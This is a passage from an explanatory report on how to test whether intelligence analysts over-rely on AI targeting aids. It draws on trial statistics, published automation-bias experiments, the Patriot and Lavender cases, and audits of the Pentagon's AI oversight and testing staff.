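The testers also have to account for chance. If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in mistakes would run from about 10 to 26 percentage points. They could then be fairly sure that the flags misled people, but not of the exact size of the effect.

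The answers are not independent, though, because each analyst gave 20 of them, and an analyst who trusts the tool tends to trust it all session. Suppose the ten analysts with the tool accepted 17, 14, 11, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 false flags, and the ten without it made 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 of the same mistakes. The totals are still 60 and 24. But if the testers compare people's averages instead of pooling the answers, they have only ten data points on each side, and the interval runs from about −4 to 40 points. Because the interval now includes zero, the tool may have caused a great many extra mistakes or none.

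Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is how alike one person's answers are. *ρ* ranges from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. In the group with the tool, *m* is 20 and *ρ* is about 0.37, so the design effect is about 8, and the group's 200 answers contain roughly as much information as 25 independent ones.

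Testing more analysts would narrow the interval, while showing each analyst more images would barely change it. If 40 analysts in each group had judged five false flags each, there would still be 200 answers per group, but with the same differences between people the interval would be about 7 to 29 points, which excludes zero.

The tool could still be harmful even if the interval includes zero, so a programme manager who reports "no significant effect" from this trial would mislead the commander. The individual counts also show that three of the ten analysts made 42 of the 60 mistakes. If interviews reveal that those three joined last month and nobody trained them, the cell has a training problem. If they work the busiest shift, the cell needs more staff. Changing the tool's threshold may not be the right answer in either case.

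Testers can also apply these rates to a normal day, when the tool raises 495 false flags and 90 correct ones. If analysts accept 30 per cent of the false flags and reject 10 per cent of the correct ones, they will pass on about 149 images without launchers and 81 with them. By this estimate their review is well worth doing, because it would remove most of the false alarms while missing nine launchers. But half the flags in the trial were correct, against 15 per cent in service. Analysts who have just rejected ten flags in a row may reject the eleventh too quickly, even if it shows a launcher. Before relying on the estimate, the testers should repeat the trial with the mix of flags that analysts will face in service.

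### The cost of trials and the evaluation harness

The obvious objection to these trials is that they take people away from their unit's work. Software can process thousands of images overnight, but according to Helmer and colleagues, testers of most systems can expect tens of participants at best. Trials also tend to come late, when the design is difficult to change.

The objection is weaker for tools that many people will use every day. Testing with twenty analysts for one eight-hour day takes 160 hours of their time. In the invented example, the cell spends about that much time on false flags in less than six weeks. Early tests with users can also save money, because if analysts misread the flags, the screen is cheaper to change while it is still a sketch. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), describes testing calibrated trust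 and human-machine teaming during development as critical to avoiding costly rework.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of testing. Developers would screen every version of a model with standalone tests, use cheaper stand-ins for team trials while they improve the design, and bring in real participants when a system is close to deployment. The stand-ins could include AI models that simulate users. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such models probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue and emotions, and would use them only for early screening. This limit matters more when testing a system for an intelligence cell than when testing an office assistant, because a large part of a military trial is testing how people perform when they are tired and under pressure. Helmer and colleagues say there is not yet a validated way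 to simulate human-machine teams.

Khosravi and Huo's method, TEAM-DESIGN, reduces the testing needed to compare a human-AI team with the human or the AI alone. Once a team is at work, its results are already recorded, but testers don't know how the human or the AI would have done alone. They first run a small pilot with the human alone, the AI alone and the team, and use it to predict the missing scores on other tasks. They then rerun only some of those tasks, chosen at random with known probabilities, to correct the predictions. If a task has a one in five chance of being rerun, its correction counts five times, to stand in for the four tasks that weren't rerun. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

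The probabilities are higher where the missing score is hard to predict, where the rerun uses little of the budget, and for the comparison the team is closer to losing. In the launcher cell, the tool's own outputs are already in the log, so almost the whole budget would go on analysts reading images without it. In a test built partly from a real study of chest X-rays, TEAM-DESIGN estimated the harder comparison more accurately than the alternatives at every budget short of rerunning everything. It can do worse than older methods when the two comparisons are about equally hard. It also assumes that tasks are independent. The answers in the launcher trial were clustered, so a cell with ten analysts would have to account for this before trusting the result.

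Agencies can also cut costs by sharing equipment and methods. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any supplier's model, runs it through set tests and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, is also meant to produce tests specific to government work at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The harness must run on classified networks, including computers with no outside connection. It must also simulate stress and failing communications reproducibly, and automatically attack models with hostile prompts.

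The agencies also want to know whether human-AI teams achieve better results than humans or AI alone, according to the notice quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). Khosravi and Huo use the same standard. The notice also calls for screens where subject matter experts can assess workload, usability and mission performance in all three conditions. Experts can judge well whether an answer is right, but they may not behave like typical users. An imagery specialist with 20 years' experience will catch mislabelled lorries that a new analyst would accept.

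ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that suppliers must make the tests hard to game and use open models to set fair performance baselines. Such a baseline would show whether a commercial product is better than a free one, but not whether either one helps analysts. To find that out, the launcher cell would still have to measure how its own people perform without the tool.

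Companies had until 24 March to respond, 13 days after the notice came out. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of an award or a working harness, though an award for classified work might go unannounced. The part that deals with people may well be the hardest to build. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the Department of Defense, concluded that a harness for AI systems needed more research, partly because it must account for how those systems interact with their human users. Software can run the AI-only condition by itself and keep the records for the other two, so each programme would not have to build its own equipment, but somebody would still have to find the analysts.

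### Behaviour under observation and after fielding

Participants know that they are in a trial, and most people check more carefully when somebody is watching, so a trial will probably underestimate over-reliance. If analysts accept 30 per cent of false flags under observation, the commander has good reason to worry about routine use, but a result of 3 per cent would be less reassuring than it looks. The trial may also overestimate how often analysts reject correct flags, because participants who suspect a trick will look for errors. A control group helps, since its members also know they are being watched, but it can't remove suspicion of the tool itself.

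Long sessions help because few people can keep up their best behaviour for a whole shift. Testers can also move part of the trial into everyday work. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. The launcher cell could add a few known false flags to each week's images. Analysts should know that this happens, but not when. The software must remove every planted image before the evening's recommendations go to the commander, who may otherwise send a drone to photograph a lorry.

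Planted images in daily work also help with the last objection, that reliance changes after fielding. Reliance could fall or rise. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which trust in AI teammates tended to decline as people discovered they had expected too much. But after months of mostly correct output, people may check less. Testers can't learn from a one-day trial which of these will happen in a particular cell.

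The tool may change as well. Richard and colleagues warn that an AI agent with a memory can behave differently from one week to the next without anybody updating it, so test evidence goes out of date unnoticed. They suggest that officials set conditions under which the evidence expires and make a named person responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They largely did not assess how people supervise agents, because that needs studies with human participants, which were outside their review. Evaluators of agents therefore have less to build on than evaluators of image detectors. Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of Helmer's co-authors, argues that systems must be retested whenever the context of use or the environment changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of operations.

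The launcher cell could repeat a short version of the trial every three months, after each model update, and before a move to different terrain. With ten analysts, a small rise in wrong acceptances could easily be due to chance, so the head of the cell should decide beforehand how large a rise would require analysts to resume comparing every flag with a second image.

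## What experiments and accidents show about reliance on AI advice

The launcher cell can learn from published experiments before it runs its own trial. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because a machine gave it. Few public experiments on either involve serving officers, and none seems to measure how far intelligence analysts rely on a language model. Staff officers used language models in experiments at the US Army War College, but Military Strategy Magazine reports the models' failings, such as unreliable calculation and poor geographical reasoning, rather than how much the officers trusted them. The best evidence comes from studies of officer cadets, Israeli military personnel and doctors, and from one very large study of the general public.

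### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no recommendation. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

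People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI switched an estimated 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, which is plausible. But about half the advice was right, and switching to right advice isn't a mistake, so these figures measure willingness to take advice more than over-reliance. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Taking the advice wouldn't make someone who is guessing less accurate, but it could make an analyst who has looked at launchers for years much less accurate.

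In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent. The two groups' average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed this difference.

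Military training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also knew more about AI and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The researchers adjusted for AI background and practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for everything that distinguishes a West Point cadet from other young people. They say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

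The paper probably overstates how often participants rejected right AI advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which would make under-reliance much the bigger problem. But Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who had the right answer from the start and kept it seems to count as rejecting the advice. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them, or 258. The reported 229 rejections would be 89 per cent of those. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, then in about 199 of the 229 the cadet was keeping a right answer. That leaves about 30 real rejections in the 59 or so rounds where the advice was right and the first answer was wrong. This is a rough estimate, since the main rounds were harder than the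 practice ones, but it suggests that the cadets ignored good advice about half the time when they needed it.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Real test results should make people trust a system more, but a unit that hears "extensively tested" may trust the system just as much whether or not the testing covered the unit's own terrain.

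### Deciding whether to shoot

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI tool used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool, especially if many civilians might die. In the second experiment, more detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

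The participants are a great strength of this study. Its comparison shows that they trusted the tool less than they trusted human officers, but they may have trusted both too much. Suppose, using invented figures, that participants approve 70 per cent of unjustified strikes when an officer recommends them and 60 per cent when the tool does. They would be averse to the algorithm but would still approve most of its bad recommendations. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases in which they know that the recommendation is wrong.

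*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference.

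The trainees' decisions left room for help to improve them. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. The study's statistical model implies that in the sharper footage the trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person had a camera. They seem to have shot most of the people carrying cameras, and correct labels did not detectably reduce that number.

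The study had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suspect that some trainees responded by ignoring all of them. If so, a warning meant to prevent over-reliance can cause under-reliance. The trainees could look at the screen and judge for themselves, whereas an officer who receives a score based on somebody's phone records has nothing comparable to look at.

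### Doctors and wrong advice

Military research has few experiments in which professionals do a version of their own job and researchers know the right answers, but medicine does have them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases without help and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 answers. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one, which works out at roughly 110 to 22.

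The advice clearly helped, but the physicians weren't especially good at telling right advice from wrong. They adopted the model's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right and their own was wrong. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs 65 per cent of the time, though this figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 51 to 78 per cent. The gain probably came from the model being right much more often than it was wrong.

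An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists found much stronger over-reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave them 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones.

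Doctors have also made too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have distrusted it, or asked it worse questions than the researchers did. In either case, a unit deciding whether to buy such a model cannot assume that access alone will bring a benefit.

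All these doctors worked on written or recorded cases, and no enemy was trying to deceive them. An intelligence analyst often never learns whether her assessment was right, so she has less chance than a doctor to discover when a tool misleads her.

### Testing the usual remedies

Designers often propose showing users how confident the model is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unaided human raters with raters who had help from a model. When the model was wrong, seeing its judgment alone made no statistically significant difference to raters' odds of giving the right label. Raters who saw the judgment with a confidence level had about 30 per cent lower odds than unaided raters. Those who saw the judgment with evidence and reasoning had 54 per cent lower odds, and with a confidence level added, the odds were still 47 per cent lower. A confidence level can protect people only if it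 is low when the model is wrong, and models sometimes report high confidence in wrong answers.

Explanations have a similarly poor record. In an experiment with 308 people answering difficult factual questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, and could use analyses written by a language model. The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, whether participants saw them all at once or in sequence. In the Israeli study, more information removed the distrust of AI, but that is an improvement only if the tool deserved as much trust as the human officers. An explanation is most likely to help if it directs the analyst to something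 she can check, for example by drawing a box around the supposed launch tube.

Asking people for their own judgment first does not always prevent over-reliance. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and some still switched to wrong answers. The same happened in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026). Participants there were right 45.7 per cent of the time before they read an AI analysis and 57.5 per cent afterwards, yet all but one of the models also did appreciable harm. Some people revised their answers because the analysis had made one detail or one possible bad outcome stand out. Everyone in these experiments answered first, so the results can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse otherwise. In the launcher cell, an analyst opening a flagged image would already know the tool's assessment, so her first judgment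 would be independent only if the software mixed in unflagged images and hid which were which.

Another approach interrupts users with prompts meant to make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Those asked to consider "what if" questions were the most accurate at judging whether the output contained errors. Those asked to examine the output's assumptions, and those given both prompts, were less accurate than people given no prompt. Only some of the differences were statistically significant, but a programme that adds a prompt without testing it may make its analysts less accurate.

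The evidence that training helps is mostly indirect. The cadets did better than the public, and experienced radiologists did better than novices, but neither study assigned people to training at random. What the training covers probably matters more than how long it lasts. Teaching people that AI makes mistakes may lead them to discount all of its advice, as the Australian trainees perhaps did. If they instead saw 50 of the tool's actual mistakes, with the snow or pipe-carrying lorries that caused them, they would have a reason to doubt some flags more than others.

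None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, but the figures from the invented trial allow a rough estimate of the effect. Analysts in that trial accepted 30 per cent of false flags and rejected 10 per cent of correct ones. If the cell requires two analysts to accept each flag, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 per cent of false flags get through. On a normal day that is 45 instead of 149. But the cell also rejects 19 per cent of correct flags, so it passes on 73 launchers instead of 81. The analysts' mistakes are probably related, because the same lorry can fool both people, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. The cell could check this by giving the same flags to pairs of analysts who can't see each other's answers.

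### The Patriot accidents

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. The software was ordinary automation rather than modern AI, but Patriot's operators had to decide whether to act on its classification, which is the kind of decision that worries people about AI advice. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

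The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The software's criteria for classifying these missiles were very broad and drew on many types from around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

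The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the aircrew couldn't see. The battery could send the encrypted query, but it didn't have the codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.

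This check was weaker than it must have looked, because the software had already used the lack of an IFF response to classify the track as hostile. The crew were partly rechecking the same evidence. An independent source might have saved the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

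Doctrine and training made things worse. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Crews trained on generic threats, without a focus on those specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The British summary calls the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command report, calls them newly trained, and both can be true.

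It would therefore be unfair to blame the accident mainly on automation bias in the crew. They followed the rules of engagement and their training. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves and the routing of aircraft. A laboratory test might have shown that the crew trusted Patriot too much, but it wouldn't have revealed the missing codes.

The Register (2004) reports that another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The British inquiry covered only the Tornado, so its detailed findings about codes and equipment may not apply to White's death.

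Distrusting a machine that is right can also cause deaths. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule telling crews to trust their instincts over the machine would not have prevented this.

### The dispute over Lavender

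The best-known recent allegation of over-reliance concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. As *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts, one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and called his role "a stamp of approval". The officers also said an internal assessment had found that about one identification in ten was wrong, but nobody has independently audited that assessment.

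The Israeli military disputes this account. In June 2024 it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not by itself make someone a lawful target. It also said that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". It said that analysts had to independently investigate each target suggested by Habsora, a related system, and that an authorised officer had to approve it. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to require.

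The public evidence doesn't settle this. The six officers can describe their own practice but may not know what every unit did, and an official statement of the procedure doesn't prove that people followed it under pressure. The Israeli experiment doesn't refute the officers' account either, because people may distrust an algorithm when they consider a few cases carefully and still approve its suggestions quickly when they have a long list and a superior who wants it finished. If commanders did lower the certainty they required, more wrong names would have reached the reviewers, and short reviews would have mattered even more.

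It is hard to believe that a reviewer can establish from intelligence records in twenty seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group, though that may be long enough to see that a lorry has no launch tube. Records of how long reviewers spent, which sources they opened and how many suggestions they rejected would help to resolve the dispute, especially if investigators could compare the accepted and rejected names with what they later learned about those people. According to NZ Herald, the intelligence reports that reached senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. Without that information, leaders can't know which claims need a closer look.

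### What carries over to a new system

Evaluators can safely assume that some users, including experienced ones, will follow wrong advice and that some will ignore correct advice. They can also assume that a human check adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the machine, as the IFF check did. These problems have appeared with different machines and in different professions over more than 20 years.

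The error rates from these studies don't transfer to other settings. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, and the physicians gave up right answers for wrong advice about 35 per cent of the time. The two studies counted slightly different things, but either figure could look like a reasonable estimate for the launcher cell, and they would lead to very different predictions. A better tool might not lower the rate either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

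Even if the physicians' rates applied to the cell, its analysts would not benefit as the physicians did. Suppose that without the tool, analysts would mistake 12 per cent of the falsely flagged images for launchers and overlook 15 per cent of the launchers. They would have judged 436 of the day's 495 false flags correctly, but at the physicians' rate they would abandon about 154 of those correct answers after seeing the flag. They would have missed about 14 of the launchers in the 90 correctly flagged images, and with the flags they would correct about nine of those misses. The physicians gained from their model because it was usually right, while 85 per cent of this tool's flags are wrong. The tool might still be worth having because analysts can use it to choose which images to open, but then the screen should present a flag as a reason to examine the image rather than as a judgement of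 what it shows.

The cell therefore still needs to run its own trial. It also has to test any remedy, such as a warning or prompt, by comparing the same screen with and without it, because a remedy that stops analysts accepting bad flags may also make them reject good ones. If the supplier later adds a language model that writes a paragraph about each flag, the cell will need a new trial even if the detector hasn't changed.

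## Assessing the organisation that will use the system

In a trial, testers decide how many flags each analyst sees and how long she has to check them. Once the tool is in service, the unit decides these things, along with who gets trained and what happens to an analyst who delays the evening's recommendations. Assessors of the organisation try to find out what these conditions will be. They look for trained staff in post, enough time for review, authority to refuse or stop, incentives that don't penalise careful work, honest reporting of errors, access to the supplier's information, and testers who don't report to the programme they are testing.

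A unit can usually produce a document for each of these. Documents are quick to collect and often accurate, but they describe what is supposed to happen. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University suggested that early field observation and regular interviews can help evaluators design the right measurements. Evaluators can then use the measurements to check whether local impressions hold on a larger scale. In the launcher cell, an assessor who has sat through two evening shifts will know which records to ask for.

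### Staff and time

Suppose the cell's staffing table lists ten analysts. On a typical day two are on loan to another unit, two are on leave or a course, and two haven't trained on the tool's current version, which leaves four to review flags. (These numbers are invented, like all the others for this tool.) The assessor can find this out from duty rosters and training records, preferably for a month she picks herself. Old organisation charts are especially unreliable now. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that the Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of the total, without assessing the impact.

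A training certificate shows that an analyst attended a course. To find out whether she can use what she learned, the assessor has to watch her work or ask her to explain the last few flags she rejected.

The unit's policy may require a human to review every flag. Earlier examples allowed 30 seconds per image. Suppose the unit now wants analysts to check each flag against a second image of the site and recent reports, and assessors time this at four minutes per flag. The tool raises 585 flags a day, so a full review needs 585 × 4 / 60 = 39 analyst-hours a day.

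Four analysts with five hours each to review flags have 20 hours in total. If they open all 585 flags, they have about two minutes for each (20 × 60 / 585). If they spend four minutes on each flag, they finish 300 and leave 285 unopened. The policy may still be true in the sense that somebody clicks on every flag, but the analysts can't be giving all of them the four-minute check.

Assessors can now rewrite the policy as a claim that evidence could contradict: "Before each evening's deadline, an analyst opens every flag and a second image of the site, and spends about four minutes comparing them." The software's logs should show when each image was on screen. Assessors should examine busy periods separately, because a daily average hides them. If half the flags arrive in the last two hours, the four analysts have only about 100 seconds for each. Assessors also need to watch some reviews,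 because an image may stay open while the analyst is away from the desk, and logs can't show whether the analyst was paying attention.

With a shortfall of 19 hours, the analysts can't complete the full review, however skilled they are. Having hours to spare would make the review possible but wouldn't guarantee it. The calculation doesn't show whether two-minute checks would be enough, but the cell could test them by repeating its trial. They might catch nearly as many mistakes. If they don't, the cell needs eight analysts on duty or fewer flags. The tool's stricter setting would cut the work to 169 flags and about 11 hours, but the tool would miss 20 more launchers a day. A staff shortage could therefore determine how sensitive the tool is without the commander having chosen that.

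The same arithmetic applies to real speed goals. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials have said publicly that they want 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour from Maven. At four minutes each, 67 people would have to be reviewing decisions at any moment. If the 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting operation did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Whoever approves the goal ought to know what counts as a decision and how many people would share the work. The officials' figure doesn't specify either, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that the goal is reckless.

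### Authority, incentives and information

An unannounced exercise is a better guide than standing orders to whether analysts can stop using the tool in practice. Assessors could feed the team a series of incorrect flags and record whether anyone stops, whom they call, how long it takes to switch the tool off, and whether the commander accepts late recommendations. They should also ask in interviews when somebody last refused to use the tool's output and what happened to that person. If nobody ever has, the tool may be very good, or the analysts may think that refusing would damage their careers.

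Incentives are harder to find in documents because few units write down that speed matters more than care. Assessors can look at what supervisors count. If the weekly briefing shows flags cleared per hour but not mistakes, analysts will notice that only speed is being measured. Assessors should interview analysts away from supervisors, and can compare their answers with how quickly they accept flags as the deadline approaches. Statements by senior leaders also matter. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. An analyst who wants to delay a recommendation may well have heard that argument, although the speech doesn't show how any particular cell behaves.

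An incident file with two entries may mean that the tool made only two serious mistakes, or that it made more and people reported only two. To tell the difference, assessors can re-examine a random sample of last month's recommendations. If they find eight wrong ones and only one is in the file, the file is missing most of the errors. They should also trace one report to see whether anyone investigated it and whether other users of the tool heard about the problem.

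Even if a contract entitles the unit to information from the supplier, that information may be hard to get. The assessor can test this by requesting something specific, such as how many training images showed snow, and timing the reply. An Air Force official complained to auditors that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Buyers may also repeat one another's mistakes. Officials at the Department of Defense and three other agencies told GAO that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons from AI purchases. Such lessons could include useful contract terms on data rights and testing. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

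Testers who sit in a separate box on an organisation chart may not be independent, so assessors should find out who pays them, who writes their performance reviews and whether they can get test data without asking the programme manager. It is also useful to compare draft reports with final ones, since any pressure on testers is likely to show in what was removed.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO's audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, shows what such an assessment can find. The auditors used documents and officials' accounts, and surveyed ten officials from different parts of the department, including the armed services, NGA and Cyber Command. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and that GAO warned against generalising from ten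 cases to the whole department.

GAO's central finding was a shortage of staff. The Responsible AI Division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, and the office had filled three by February 2026. GAO found that the shortage had held back further steps the office wanted to take. The authorised number doesn't prove that the work needs ten people, and GAO notes that the department leaves much of the implementation to its component organisations. War on the Rocks attributes recent departures to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

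Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. This count comes from the office's own records and gives every effort equal weight. One of the first efforts to be finished required each component to designate or hire someone to lead on Responsible AI. A component could meet that requirement by giving the title to someone who already had a full workload.

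The clearest example of compliance only on paper is the Responsible AI Working Council, which the department set up in 2021 as its permanent forum for solving shared problems. The council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, although the department's guidance still provided for it. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four components had difficulties during that time that they thought collaboration would have eased. Similarly, nine of the ten components surveyed had included oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had done the same for oversight activities.

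Some of the survey answers are ambiguous. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use and four said they had not, but a team that looked for risks and found some may be better prepared than one that hasn't looked. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, so those projects may not have broken any rule.

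GAO recommended writing a charter for the council that sets out its members' responsibilities and how often it should meet, and addressing the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to identify its AI workforce. GAO reported that the department had planned to finish labelling AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out that recommendation in full.

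The department agreed with both new recommendations by email. It had made neither change by 22 October, but that means little only eight days after publication. More worryingly, officials had told the auditors that the office was unlikely to fill vacancies or add staff while it was being restructured. The office had moved under the department's research and engineering chief in August 2025. The charter would cost almost nothing, so the staffing figure will be the better test of the department's commitment.

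### The testers' own capacity

Evaluators also need staff, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. To justify the cut, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. The memo said the office would still carry out its legal duties and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

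The size of the cut depends on whether it is measured against authorised posts or actual staff. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, so a reduction to 30 removed about three-quarters of them. But Military Times (2025) reported that only 94 people worked there, 82 of them civilians. By that count, the cut removed just under two-thirds of the civilians and about half of all staff.

By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 authorised civilian posts. GAO's breakdown shows nine posts in the cyber programme, down from ten before the cuts, and five in land warfare, down from 19. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that one of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies. It also reports that programmes left the oversight list for several reasons, including cancellations and completed tests,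 so the staff cuts can't explain all the removals.

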